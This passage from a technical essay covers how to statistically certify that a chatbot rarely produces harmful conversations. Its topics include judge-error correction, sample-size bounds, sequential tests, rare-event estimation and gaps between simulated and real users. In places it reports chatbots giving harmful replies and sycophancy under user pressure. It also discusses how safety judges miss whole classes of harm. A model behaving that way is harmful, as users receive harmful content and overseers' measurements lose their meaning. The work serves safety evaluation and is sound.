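With this judge, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below about 9% and too low when it is above. C3LLM uses GPT-4o as its judge, so its intervals bound how often GPT-4o reports harm, which may be more or less often than harm occurs.

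A judge's errors also accumulate over a conversation. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 9.6% of harmless ten-turn conversations. An auditor should therefore measure the judge's accuracy on whole conversations, not just on single replies.

### Correcting for the judge

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

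p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is 0.00089/0.89 = 0.001, the true value. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to language-model judges. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from a human-labeled calibration set, and widen the confidence interval to account for error in those estimates. Their paper deals with the share of correct answers, but the algebra is the same for the share of violations.

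For rare violations, the correction depends heavily on the estimated specificity. If the true specificity is 0.99 but the auditor estimates 0.989, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. If the estimate is 0.995, the corrected rate is 0.66%, more than six times the true violation rate. Estimating a specificity of 0.99 to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 human-labeled harmless conversations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor overall, so that sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. If both are 0.6, the formula divides by 0.2, which multiplies any error in the observed rate by five.

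*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to test whether a failure rate is below a set limit. It converts the limit into the rate at which the judge would flag conversations, then lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty about the judge. It also derives when this works better than using only the human-labeled set. When the limit and the true rate are both about 0.1%, a judge with 90% sensitivity meets that condition only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 7 in 10,000 harmless conversations. The example judge wrongly flags 100 in 10,000. Feng and colleagues add that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures.

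A less laborious approach is to have people review every flagged conversation. In the example, the judge flags 1,089 out of 100,000 conversations, and reviewers confirm 90 of them as violations. Dividing 90 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 gives 100 violations, the correct number. Review removes the false alarms, but the result still depends on knowing what fraction of violations the judge misses.

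### When the judge misses a whole class of harm

Sensitivity is an average over different kinds of harm, so it changes with the mix of violations. Suppose half of all violations are explicit instructions, which the judge catches 90% of the time, and half are subtle manipulation, which it never catches. If the calibration set contains only explicit instructions, the auditor will estimate a sensitivity of 0.9. If the true violation rate is 0.1%, the corrected rate will then be 0.05%. If a new model fails only by manipulation, the corrected rate will be zero no matter how often it fails.

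If one in 1,000 conversations contains a violation, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only one on average, so the auditor has to add known examples to measure sensitivity. Those examples come from the kinds of harm that people have already thought of. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), a test set of conversations with companion chatbots, people reviewed only conversations that at least four out of six language models had flagged, so any harm that all six missed could not enter the test set. Such shared blind spots appeared in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese test of single replies, where all seven judges missed most of the unsafe replies to one type of disguised request.

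### Measured accuracy of judges

Recent measurements suggest that judges are useful but far from accurate enough to certify rare violations. In *DailySafe* (2026), which tests multi-turn conversations with images, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with human safety verdicts in 269 of 300 cases (89.7%). Overall agreement can be misleading, because a judge that passed every conversation would score 90% if only 10% were unsafe. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) reports similar average safety scores from the judge and from people on 50 samples (2.77 and 2.81 in one setting), but averages can match even when individual verdicts differ.

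*CompliBench* (2026) tests whether LLM judges notice when a customer-service chatbot or similar system breaks its guidelines in a multi-turn dialogue. Even leading models had only modest accuracy, because they were too strict with compliant turns and missed real violations. A small model trained for the task did as well or better. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are better at recognizing violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

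*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports how often an older judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, missed unsafe replies and flagged safe ones when it assessed agents with and without memories carried over from earlier tasks. Without memories, the judge flagged 79 of 83 unsafe replies and 35 of 772 safe ones. With memories, it flagged 175 of 177 unsafe replies and 112 of 678 safe ones, so its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 16.5%. An auditor who calibrated the judge on the first set and applied the correction to the second would estimate that 32% of replies were unsafe, when the true figure was 21%. A judge therefore needs to be recalibrated whenever the product or the model under test changes.

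### Is a partial property worth certifying?

One view is that conversational safety cannot be written as a formula. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge in their work on Lumos that desirable behavior often derives from human ethics, which is "not inherently formal". Li and colleagues note that traffic law gives the designers of self-driving cars rules to formalize, whereas nobody had written down which conversations count as jailbreaks. Overly broad rules penalize harmless discussion of sensitive topics, while overly narrow ones miss attacks. People also disagree about what is harmful, and Feng and colleagues warn against confusing statistical validity with moral correctness.

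Others hold that many important requirements are narrow enough to formalize. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a system that blocks any tool call that would break a rule such as "authenticate before accessing data". In its tests, the agents followed the rules every time. In a simulated security center, *CaMeLoT* caught all seven plans that broke rules about order, approval or untrusted data, while a simplified checker that looked only at individual calls caught one. Software logs record most of the facts needed to check such rules, so the results depend little on the judge's opinion.

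The first view is right about words such as "harmful", but this is a weaker objection to certification than it seems. The temporal part of a policy is usually easy to write, and the difficulty is in determining the facts it refers to. A certificate can support a strict limit when the product itself records the fact, such as a click on a consent button or a request for a patient's file. If the fact depends on a judge's opinion, the limit has to allow for the judge's errors, and the certificate should state how people measured them.

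Partial properties can also be combined. If five properties each have a violation probability of at most 0.2%, the probability of violating at least one of them is at most 1%. But a chatbot that refuses every request would satisfy most prohibitions, so the set should include at least one duty to help, such as the crisis rule. The certificate should also list its properties by name instead of calling the chatbot "safe".

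## How many conversations a guarantee needs

The stricter the limit on the violation probability, the more conversations an audit has to include. The simplest case is a clean record. If the true violation probability is p, then n independent conversations contain no violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a risk of p with 95% confidence, the tester needs this probability to be at most δ = 0.05, which gives

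n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

For small risks, this is close to 3/p. The table compares it with the number the Okamoto bound requires for the same conclusion, also with no failures observed.

| Risk to rule out | Clean-record formula | Okamoto bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 1.5 trillion |

The Okamoto bound requires more conversations than necessary here because it always allows for an outcome variance of 0.25, which is the variance at p = 0.5. At p = 0.001, the variance is only about 0.001.

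These figures apply the whole 5% error allowance to the upper bound. C3LLM splits the allowance between the two ends of its interval, so its upper bound after 50 clean conversations is 7.1%, compared with 5.8% here.

An audit can allow for some violations if it includes more conversations. A tester can rule out a risk of 1% with at most one violation in 473 conversations, or at most two in 628, as long as the number of conversations is fixed in advance. If the judge catches only 90% of violations, a test that allows none needs 332 conversations instead of 299. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, a perfectly safe chatbot has a 5% chance of completing 299 conversations without a flag, so people have to review the flagged ones.

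### Sound and unsound intervals

When a sample contains violations, the tester needs an interval for the violation probability p. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if it reaches its stated confidence level for every possible p. The Okamoto bound and the Clopper–Pearson, Blyth–Still–Casella and Wang methods are sound. The last two give shorter intervals but are complicated to program and slow to compute. The Wald, Wilson, Agresti–Coull, arcsine and logit intervals are unsound, although several of them are standard in statistics textbooks. A corrected Wilson interval comes closer to being sound, but at high confidence levels it still falls below the stated level when p is near 0 or 1.

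When harm is rare, a Wald interval can contain the true risk much less often than its nominal level implies. Suppose the true risk is 0.1% and the tester runs 1,000 conversations. There is a 37% chance that none contains a violation, in which case the interval shrinks to the single point zero and misses the true risk. A nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true risk only about 63% of the time.

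For a margin of ±0.01 at 95% confidence, Clopper–Pearson needs at most 9,701 runs, about half as many as the Okamoto bound.

Budde and colleagues also surveyed the default methods in statistical model checking tools. Of the eight tools that compute an interval from a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method, and three of those used the Okamoto bound. Of the ten that choose the number of runs to reach a given margin, only two used a sound method, the Okamoto bound in both cases. PRISM offers that bound too, but its default was an unsound interval based on Student's t-distribution.

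### Stopping when the result looks good

Many of the unsound tools compute an interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. This invalidates the guarantee even if each interval would be sound for a fixed number of runs.

Extending the clean-record test after a violation increases the chance of wrongly passing a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot has a true risk of exactly 1%. A tester runs 299 conversations and, if there is one violation, extends the sample to 473 and passes the chatbot if there are no more. Each test alone has a 5% chance of error, but having two chances to pass raises this to 7.6%. A further extension to 628 conversations raises it to 9.3%.

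Stopping once the interval reaches a given width has a similar effect. A Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower when the observed share of violations is close to zero. For a total width of 0.1, a tester who finds no violations can stop after 36 conversations, while one who finds violations in about half of them needs around 400. The tester therefore stops earliest after a lucky run with few violations, when the estimate is most likely to be too low. Budde and colleagues calculated that, at a nominal 90% confidence level, this rule gives a correct interval less than 90% of the time for some values of p.

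Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. For the most efficient kinds of fixed-sample interval, a tester who keeps sampling and recomputing is certain to reach a point where the interval excludes the true value, and can get a wrong answer by stopping there. They found the same reuse of the error allowance in most earlier work on learning Markov decision processes from samples, where it invalidates the published proofs.

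One remedy is to always run the largest number of conversations that could be necessary. Another is to use part of the error allowance on a pilot sample. Suppose a tester wants a margin of ±0.001 and finds no violations in 500 pilot conversations. Using one of the five percentage points in that allowance, the tester can conclude that the risk p is below 0.92%. The main sample then needs about 40,000 conversations, compared with about 960,000 if p could be anything.

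### Wald's sequential test

A tester who only needs a pass-or-fail verdict can stop early without losing the guarantee. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. For example, a tester could use it to distinguish an acceptable risk of 0.005 or less from an unacceptable risk of 0.015 or more, accepting a 5% chance of error in each direction.

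1. The tester starts with a score of zero.
2. After each clean conversation, the tester adds ln(0.995/0.985), or about 0.0101, because a clean conversation is slightly more likely at the lower risk.
3. After each violation, the tester subtracts ln(0.015/0.005), or about 1.10, because a violation is three times as likely at the higher risk.
4. If the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, the chatbot passes. If it falls to −2.94, the chatbot fails. Otherwise the tester runs another conversation.

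A chatbot with no violations passes after 292 conversations. Each violation adds about 110 conversations to the total, counting the one with the violation and the 109 clean ones needed to offset it. A chatbot fails if it has three violations in the first 37 conversations.

A chatbot whose true risk is 1.5% or more has at most about a 5% chance of passing, so a pass supports an upper limit of 1.5%. The support for a limit of 0.5% is weaker. The clean-record formula reaches the same 1.5% limit with 199 conversations, but a chatbot with an acceptable risk of 0.5% would have a violation among those 199, and so fail, about 63% of the time. Wald's test needs at least 93 more conversations, but it can continue after a violation, and it passes the same chatbot about 95% of the time.

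The test gives no guarantee when the true risk is in the indifference region, between 0.005 and 0.015. A chatbot with a true risk of 1% passes roughly four times in ten, and neither verdict counts as an error. Budde and colleagues call the test sound provided this region is treated as the margin of error. A certificate therefore has to state both ends of the region.

The region also determines how many conversations the test needs. In this example, the test takes about 580 conversations on average at a risk of 0.5%, 410 at 1.5% and 780 near the middle. A fixed-sample test with the same error limits would need about 1,050. If the tester narrows the region to between 0.9% and 1.1%, the average for a chatbot at the upper end rises to about 12,700.

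Wald's score limits are also slightly approximate. They guarantee only that a chatbot with a risk of 0.015 passes with probability at most 1/19, or 5.3%. To guarantee 5%, the tester can raise the upper score limit to ln 20, and a clean chatbot then needs 297 conversations to pass.

### Confidence sequences

Wald's test requires the tester to choose two risks in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every conversation, and the tester can stop at any time for any reason. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary intervals by the position of "for all n". For all n, the ordinary interval after n conversations has a 95% chance of containing the true value. With a confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that the intervals contain the true value for all n at once.

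*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, gives a simple way to build intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops. It divides the error allowance δ among all sample sizes, with a share of 6δ/(π²n²) for the interval after n observations. These shares add up to δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. Each interval then uses the Okamoto bound with its own share. After 738 conversations, the margin is ±0.109, compared with ±0.05 for a sample size fixed in advance. Getting down to ±0.05 with this method takes about 4,170 conversations, more than five times as many as with a fixed sample.

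Kueffner and colleagues include more efficient sequences based on betting. For example, a gambler could start with one coin and bet against the claim that a chatbot's risk is at least 1%. Each clean conversation multiplies the gambler's capital by 0.997/0.99, and each violation multiplies it by 0.3. If the claim is true, the capital doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 coins is at most 1/20. If it does reach 20, a tester can reject the claim with 95% confidence, however often they checked. This takes 426 conversations if all are clean, compared with 299 for a test that fixes the number in advance, and each violation adds about 172.

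In experiments on Markov decision processes, Kueffner and colleagues' method needed on average one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method. Part of this reduction came from a better way of choosing what to sample, so the result doesn't predict the reduction for conversations, where the tester draws complete runs.

Sequential methods can also end without a verdict. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, samples replies to a prompt until the evidence shows that the error rate is below or above a limit, or until the budget runs out. The system gives an answer only if the rate is shown to be below the limit. An auditor likewise needs to be able to report "undecided", because otherwise there is pressure to keep sampling until the chatbot passes.

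### Branching conversations at intermediate stages

All of these methods need at least about 3/p conversations to rule out a risk of p. But if harm usually develops in stages, a tester can estimate its probability with far fewer by using importance splitting, which *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) describes for statistical model checking. This method writes a small probability as a product of larger ones, each the probability of reaching one stage from the stage before.

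Suppose the chatbot gives harmful instructions only after it has engaged with a dangerous topic and then given some technical detail, and each of these three steps has a probability of 0.1.

1. The tester starts 1,000 conversations and stops each one when the chatbot engages with the topic or the horizon is reached. About 100 reach the first stage, and the tester saves their histories.
2. The tester starts 1,000 new branches from these histories, picking a history at random for each branch. About 100 branches reach the second stage.
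3. The tester starts another 1,000 branches from the histories saved at the second stage. About 100 end in harm.
4. Multiplying the three observed shares gives an estimate of about 0.001.

If every history saved at a stage is equally likely to lead to the next stage, the squared relative error is the sum of (1 − pᵢ)/(pᵢN) over the stages, where N is the number of branches at each stage. In this example, the sum is 3 × 0.9/100 = 0.027, so the relative error is about 16%. Plain sampling needs about 37,000 complete conversations for the same precision, compared with 3,000 partial ones.

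The error depends heavily on where the tester places the stages. *Model Checking as Control* (2015) notes that the variance is lowest when the steps have about equal probabilities. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01, the product is still 0.001 but the relative error doubles to 32%. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) distinguishes two ways of branching. Fixed Effort, the version above, starts a set number of branches from each stage. RESTART splits a run whenever it moves up a stage and merges the copies when they fall back. RESTART could suit conversations that drift toward and away from a dangerous topic.

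Splitting requires only the ability to restore a saved conversation, including the simulated user's state and anything the product has stored in memory, and not access to the model's weights. But it gives an estimate without an exact finite-sample guarantee. The usual confidence intervals are asymptotic, meaning they become accurate as the number of branches grows, and nobody can say in advance how many branches are enough.

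The stages may also fail to identify which histories lead to harm. Suppose that the overall risk is again 0.001 and that, of the histories at the first stage, 1% always lead to harm and the rest never do. With 1,000 initial conversations, the tester has a 37% chance of saving none of the dangerous histories. If that happens, the estimate is zero, however many branches the tester adds later.

### Estimating rare replies

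Researchers have tried splitting and related methods on single replies, where they can check the results by brute force. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, split and merge half-written replies, weighting each copy so that the estimate stays correct on average. In one test, a very small story-writing model produced a toxic story with a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. With 14,336 samples per run, their best method was about as precise as plain sampling with twice as many. Its average estimate was close to the true value, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability itself. When they grouped the unfinished stories by toxicity score alone, the method did worse than plain sampling, probably because one can rarely tell from the first few words how a story will end.

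Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter the model's activations to make an unsafe copy, sample replies from the copy and weight each reply to correct for the change. If the copy is 50 times as likely as the original to write a reply, that reply counts as one-fiftieth of a reply. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

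Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests that used no jailbreak. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies to each request by brute force, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

Importance sampling has three drawbacks for auditing conversations. It requires the model's token probabilities. The weights of successive replies multiply, so over ten turns a few conversations could dominate the average. It can also miss harm that the unsafe copy rarely produces. Liu, Didier and colleagues show this by broadening the definition of toxicity after sampling and reusing the old samples. Importance sampling of this kind underestimated the new probability by 58%, while most versions of their own method were within about 2%.

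*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies still rarer outputs in transformers with one to four layers. It compares methods for estimating how often random inputs make a chosen token the model's top prediction, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, while the true values came from about 4.3 billion runs. Searching for inputs that trigger the token gave better estimates than extrapolating from typical activations, and both did better than plain sampling.

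In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to the activations of the same kind of model. Their method usually had the smallest errors when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older extrapolation method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor should usually prefer overestimates. But neither method gives a bound, and results on models small enough to check by brute force may not carry over to a large one.

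### Forecasting rare behavior at deployment scale

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a test to a much larger deployment. They measure the probability, p, that each test query produces a harmful output. Among the most dangerous queries, they find that −ln(−ln p) increases roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

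Suppose the worst query in 100 has a harm probability of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 100,000 will have a harm probability of about 2%.

The researchers tested this on Claude models from 2024, mostly by calculating the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34%, including some of the close ones, were too low.

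When the forecast is 2%, the true figure could therefore easily be 0.2% or 20%. The method extends a fitted line without providing a confidence interval, so it doesn't give the bound that a certificate needs. It also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. It is still useful for deciding which risks deserve more testing, because it can reveal a problem that no test query has yet triggered.

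### The number of tries before an unsafe reply

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) ask how many replies to a prompt a user can generate before the first unsafe one. If each reply is independently unsafe with probability 0.001, the first unsafe reply comes after 1,000 tries on average. But in one case in ten it comes within the first 106, so a usage limit based on the average would be far too high.

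The method trains a model to predict how many replies each prompt will take to produce an unsafe one, then uses a second set of prompts to turn the prediction into a lower bound that holds for a chosen share of new prompts, such as 90%. The tester can limit the number of replies differently for each prompt but must set the limit before seeing any replies. If no unsafe reply appears within the limit, the method records only that the first one would come later.

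The guarantee holds even if the replies depend on one another in any way, so it is relevant to users who regenerate a reply or change tactics after a refusal. The prompts must still be independent draws from one distribution. Because the 90% is an average over prompts, the remaining 10% could include the most dangerous ones.

The guarantee also loosens when there are few calibration prompts. By Davidov and colleagues' theorem, keeping the guaranteed share within five percentage points of the target at 95% confidence takes at least 8,400 calibration prompts, even in the most favorable case. The method can be more accurate in practice, but an auditor can rely only on what the theorem guarantees.

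### Computing costs

*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* ran 20 simulations with the tool MultiVeStA. They took 8,917 seconds because each one called the language model 61 times, at about 7.3 seconds per call.

The low number of simulations is also a concern. According to the survey by Budde and colleagues, MultiVeStA by default stops once a textbook confidence interval is narrow enough, which is unsound. This probably mattered little in an experiment whose results barely varied. But for a yes-or-no property such as harm, 20 harmless conversations also show no variation, and they rule out only risks above 14%.

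If each reply takes 7.3 seconds, a ten-turn conversation takes 73 seconds, not counting the simulated user and the judge. Run one after another, the 299 conversations for a limit of 1% take six hours, the 2,995 for 0.1% take two and a half days, and the three million for one in a million take almost seven years. Running 1,000 conversations in parallel reduces the seven years to two and a half days but costs the same. At an assumed ten cents per conversation, the three audits would cost about $30, $300 and $300,000. A tester who checks several properties separately needs somewhat larger samples, because the tester has to divide the error allowance among them. The developer also has to pay for the audit again after each change to the model, its filters or its standing instructions, since any of these can change the violation probability.

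## Whether simulated users can stand for real ones

An audit of three million conversations is affordable only because software writes the user's messages. The certificate therefore applies to conversations with simulated users. Extending it to real users requires evidence that they write similar messages and that the chatbot responds to both kinds of user in the same way.

### Five sources of user messages

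| Source | Example | Reacts to the reply? | New conversations on demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query graph | Prewritten questions linked by similarity | Only by picking another prewritten question | Yes |
| Persona | A language model told to play an impatient customer | Yes | Yes |
| Trained simulator | A language model fine-tuned on real users' messages | Yes | Yes |
| Replayed logs | Recorded chats with an earlier chatbot | No | No |
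| Live traffic | A random sample of current chats | Yes, the users are real | Only as users write them |

A query graph such as the one in C3LLM lets researchers compute the exact probability of each sequence of questions, but any message not written in advance has probability zero.

A persona can produce any message, and testers usually judge its realism by reading its messages. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which tests chatbots for harm to their users, instructs its simulator to write briefly, reveal information gradually and vary its effort. The benchmark also adds typing errors. Five of the project's own experts then rated the realism of the simulated users from 1 to 10.

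Trained simulators learn from records of conversations instead of following instructions. The records usually come from WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. Using live traffic removes the need for a simulator, but that traffic exists only after release, usually only the provider can see it, and any harm found in it has already reached someone.

### Recorded users and new replies

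Logs contain real user messages, but each message after the first responds to what the old chatbot said. Suppose a user asked for a dinner recipe, the old chatbot suggested three dishes, and the user wrote, "The second one, but without nuts." If the new chatbot starts by asking about allergies, that message no longer makes sense, and replaying it would test the chatbot on a user who ignores its replies. The problem is worst when the old chatbot refused a request and the user gave up, because the log doesn't show what that user would have asked after getting an answer.

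The OpenAI researchers who simulated deployment avoided this by having the new model generate only the next reply in each recorded conversation. This gives a rate of misbehavior per reply, after histories that an older model helped write, but not the probability that a ten-turn conversation with the new model turns harmful. For example, if the old model always declined a kind of role-play that the new one accepts, no recorded history will include that role-play already under way.

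An auditor could also use importance sampling, weighting each recorded conversation by the new model's probability of writing the recorded replies divided by the old model's. But the weights again vary too much. If the new model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 10% lower than the old model did, the weight is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%.

Statistical model checking has treated recorded runs as a separate problem since at least 2005, when Younes's *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* distinguished systems that a tester can run on demand from systems known only through a fixed set of recorded runs. (The title's "black-box" refers to the second kind, whereas *Lumos* uses the word for any model with hidden weights.) A tester who can run the system chooses the error limits first and samples until the test meets them. With a fixed set, the tester gets only a p-value, the probability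 of a result at least as extreme if the rejected hypothesis were true, and cannot guarantee in advance that it will be small.

Live traffic falls between the two because new conversations keep arriving, but the tester cannot restore a real user to an earlier point and let the conversation continue differently. This rules out importance splitting and the replay test for nested properties.

Recorded runs must also be representative, which is harder to ensure when some are incomplete. In an example by Younes, a property holds in 63% of runs, but the recordings stop halfway. Of 100 recordings, 39 already satisfy the property and 61 leave it undecided. Dropping the 61 leaves 39 successes out of 39, which supports the false claim that the property holds in at least 90% of runs, with a p-value of 0.016.

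A logged conversation is complete if the user ended it, but the log may cut it off before then. Suppose 1,000 logged conversations include 10 with harm, 290 that finished without harm, and 700 that were cut off before any harm occurred. The violation rate is 1% if none of the 700 would have led to harm and 71% if all of them would have. Dropping the 700 gives an unjustified estimate of 3.3%.

### How simulated users differ from people

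In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same customer-service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers gave more information at once than people did, stayed polite and rarely complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The simulated customers also rated the agent more favorably. On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

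More capable models simulated users more realistically in OpenAI's GPT series, but not consistently elsewhere. A prompt designed to correct the known faults made some features more human, but the simulator's overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a trial of 50 tasks.

Simulated users also organize their requests differently. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations about planning trips, recipes, gifts and courses of study, 2,124 of them by 146 people and 1,856 simulated. People more often built up their request step by step, while simulators tended to ask for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. Multi-turn safety tests are meant to catch harm that develops gradually, and they may miss it if the simulator asks for everything at once.

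Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared whole distributions of behavior.

1. They took 5,000 real WildChat conversations about coding or writing and gave each user's goal to 24 simulators.
2. A language model described how the user behaved in every real and simulated conversation, including the requests, the feedback and the style.
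3. An algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters.
4. The researchers compared how often real and simulated users fell into each cluster, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

For coding, two groups of real users differed by 0.028, while the closest simulator differed from real users by 0.246. For writing, the figures were 0.020 and 0.466, excluding a simulator whose training data overlapped with the test. Larger simulators were not always closer to real users, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama model came closer than a 70-billion-parameter one. Part of the gap may come from the chatbots, because the real users talked to older OpenAI models and the simulated users talked to a Qwen model.

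A simulator can match real users on average and still be wrong about the people who matter most. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom later paid. Chen gave a simulator the real conversation up to a certain point and compared its next message with the one the customer had sent. A language model classified both messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy. The simulator was 0.09 steps too close to buying for customers who later paid and 0.40 steps too close for those who did not. Customers who did not pay resisted in 25.1% of their real messages but in only 13.5% of the simulated ones.

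Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient nearly eliminated the average error, which went from +0.24 to −0.04. But the difference between the two groups barely changed, from 0.304 to 0.285, because the simulator now made the eventual buyers too resistant. Someone checking only the average error would have accepted the simulator. In a safety audit, an average could hide errors in a small group, such as users in crisis.

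Simulated users can react unrealistically even when their overall rates of behavior look plausible. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated users in WildChat conversations where the chatbot challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. Real users pushed back 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on the OpenAI model GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its behavior depended more on whether the chatbot was wrong. Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded to challenges about as people did, but pushed back far more often overall. Language models supplied all the labels in this study, so the exact rates are uncertain.

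This affects tests of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to give in to users who disagree. If the simulated user objects mainly when the chatbot is wrong, the test rarely shows whether the chatbot abandons a correct answer under pressure.

Training a simulator on real dialogues helps in some respects. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant with a role-playing simulator and another with a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat, then asked 283 people to compare each with the original assistant. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 51% of comparisons, no better than chance, while the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58%. But UserLM-8b, a simulator also trained on WildChat, scored only 62.0 on the resemblance scale of Zhou and colleagues, lower than many models that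 had only been told to play a customer. Zhou and colleagues attribute its poor results partly to trouble following complex role-play instructions.

None of these studies compared how often real and simulated users encounter harm. They measured task success, behavior in coding and writing, sales, and the quality of assistants. The study of pushback is the closest to safety, because safety tests apply that kind of pressure. Simulated users make customer-service agents look more capable, but we cannot assume that they also make chatbots look safer. A polite simulator may hide harm by accepting refusals that a real user would argue with, and one that argues too much may exaggerate the harm.

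### What a mismatch does to the bound

Let P be the conversation distribution in the test and Q the one in deployment. The transport assumption then becomes a claim about how far Q can differ from P. One measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of conversations. The conversations that violate the property form one such set, so

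violation probability under Q ≤ violation probability under P + total variation distance.

With a distance of 0.05, a bound of 0.001 becomes 0.051. As with doubt about the assumptions, more test conversations would hardly help.

A distance of 0.05 is also a demanding requirement. Given one conversation that is equally likely to be real or simulated, the best possible judge identifies which it is with probability (1 + distance)/2. At 0.05, that is 52.5%, barely better than guessing. If a program can do this with 80% accuracy, the distance is at least 0.6. Failing to find such a program doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better program might exist.

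The comparison by Mehri and colleagues suggests that current simulators are far from this target. The closest coding simulator had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.246 from real users. Sorting conversations into clusters can only reduce this divergence, and the total variation distance is never smaller than the divergence, so the distance is at least about 0.2, allowing for sampling noise. Even half that distance would raise a bound of 0.001 to about 0.1.

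The other approach limits ratios instead of differences. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of all its messages. If the same model answers in the test and in deployment, its factors cancel when we divide Q by P, leaving only those of the user:

Q(conversation) / P(conversation) = ∏ q(uᵢ | history) / p(uᵢ | history).

Here p and q are the probabilities of the user's message uᵢ in the test and in deployment. If no message is more than 1.5 times as likely in deployment as in the test, no ten-turn conversation is more than about 58 times as likely (1.5¹⁰). The violation probability can therefore grow by at most the same factor, so a bound of 0.001 becomes 0.058. To certify a bound of 0.001 in deployment, the tester needs about 173,000 conversations without a violation instead of 2,995.

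For a bound of 0.001, the two methods give similar results. For a bound of one in a million, the first still gives about 0.05, while the second gives 0.000058. The ratio is much more useful for rare harm, but its condition is stricter. It has to hold for every message after every history, and a query graph doesn't meet it because real users write messages to which the graph gives probability zero. A language model gives most messages some probability, but 1.5 is still a tight limit. In a message of 30 tokens, each token could be only about 1.4% more likely on average from real users than from the model.

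Broad categories of messages also exceed the limit. In the sales data, weighted to the actual mix of buyers and non-buyers, real customers resisted in about 22.5% of messages and simulated customers in 13.5% after the same conversation histories. The ratio is 1.66, so there must be at least one message that real customers are at least 1.66 times as likely to send as simulated ones. A factor of 1.66 per message compounds to about 160 over ten turns.

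Both calculations assume the worst case, in which the conversations missing from the test are the harmful ones. Much of the mismatch may be irrelevant to safety. A chatbot might be just as safe with curt users as with polite ones, but the tester needs evidence of that before using a smaller correction.

### When the model suspects a test

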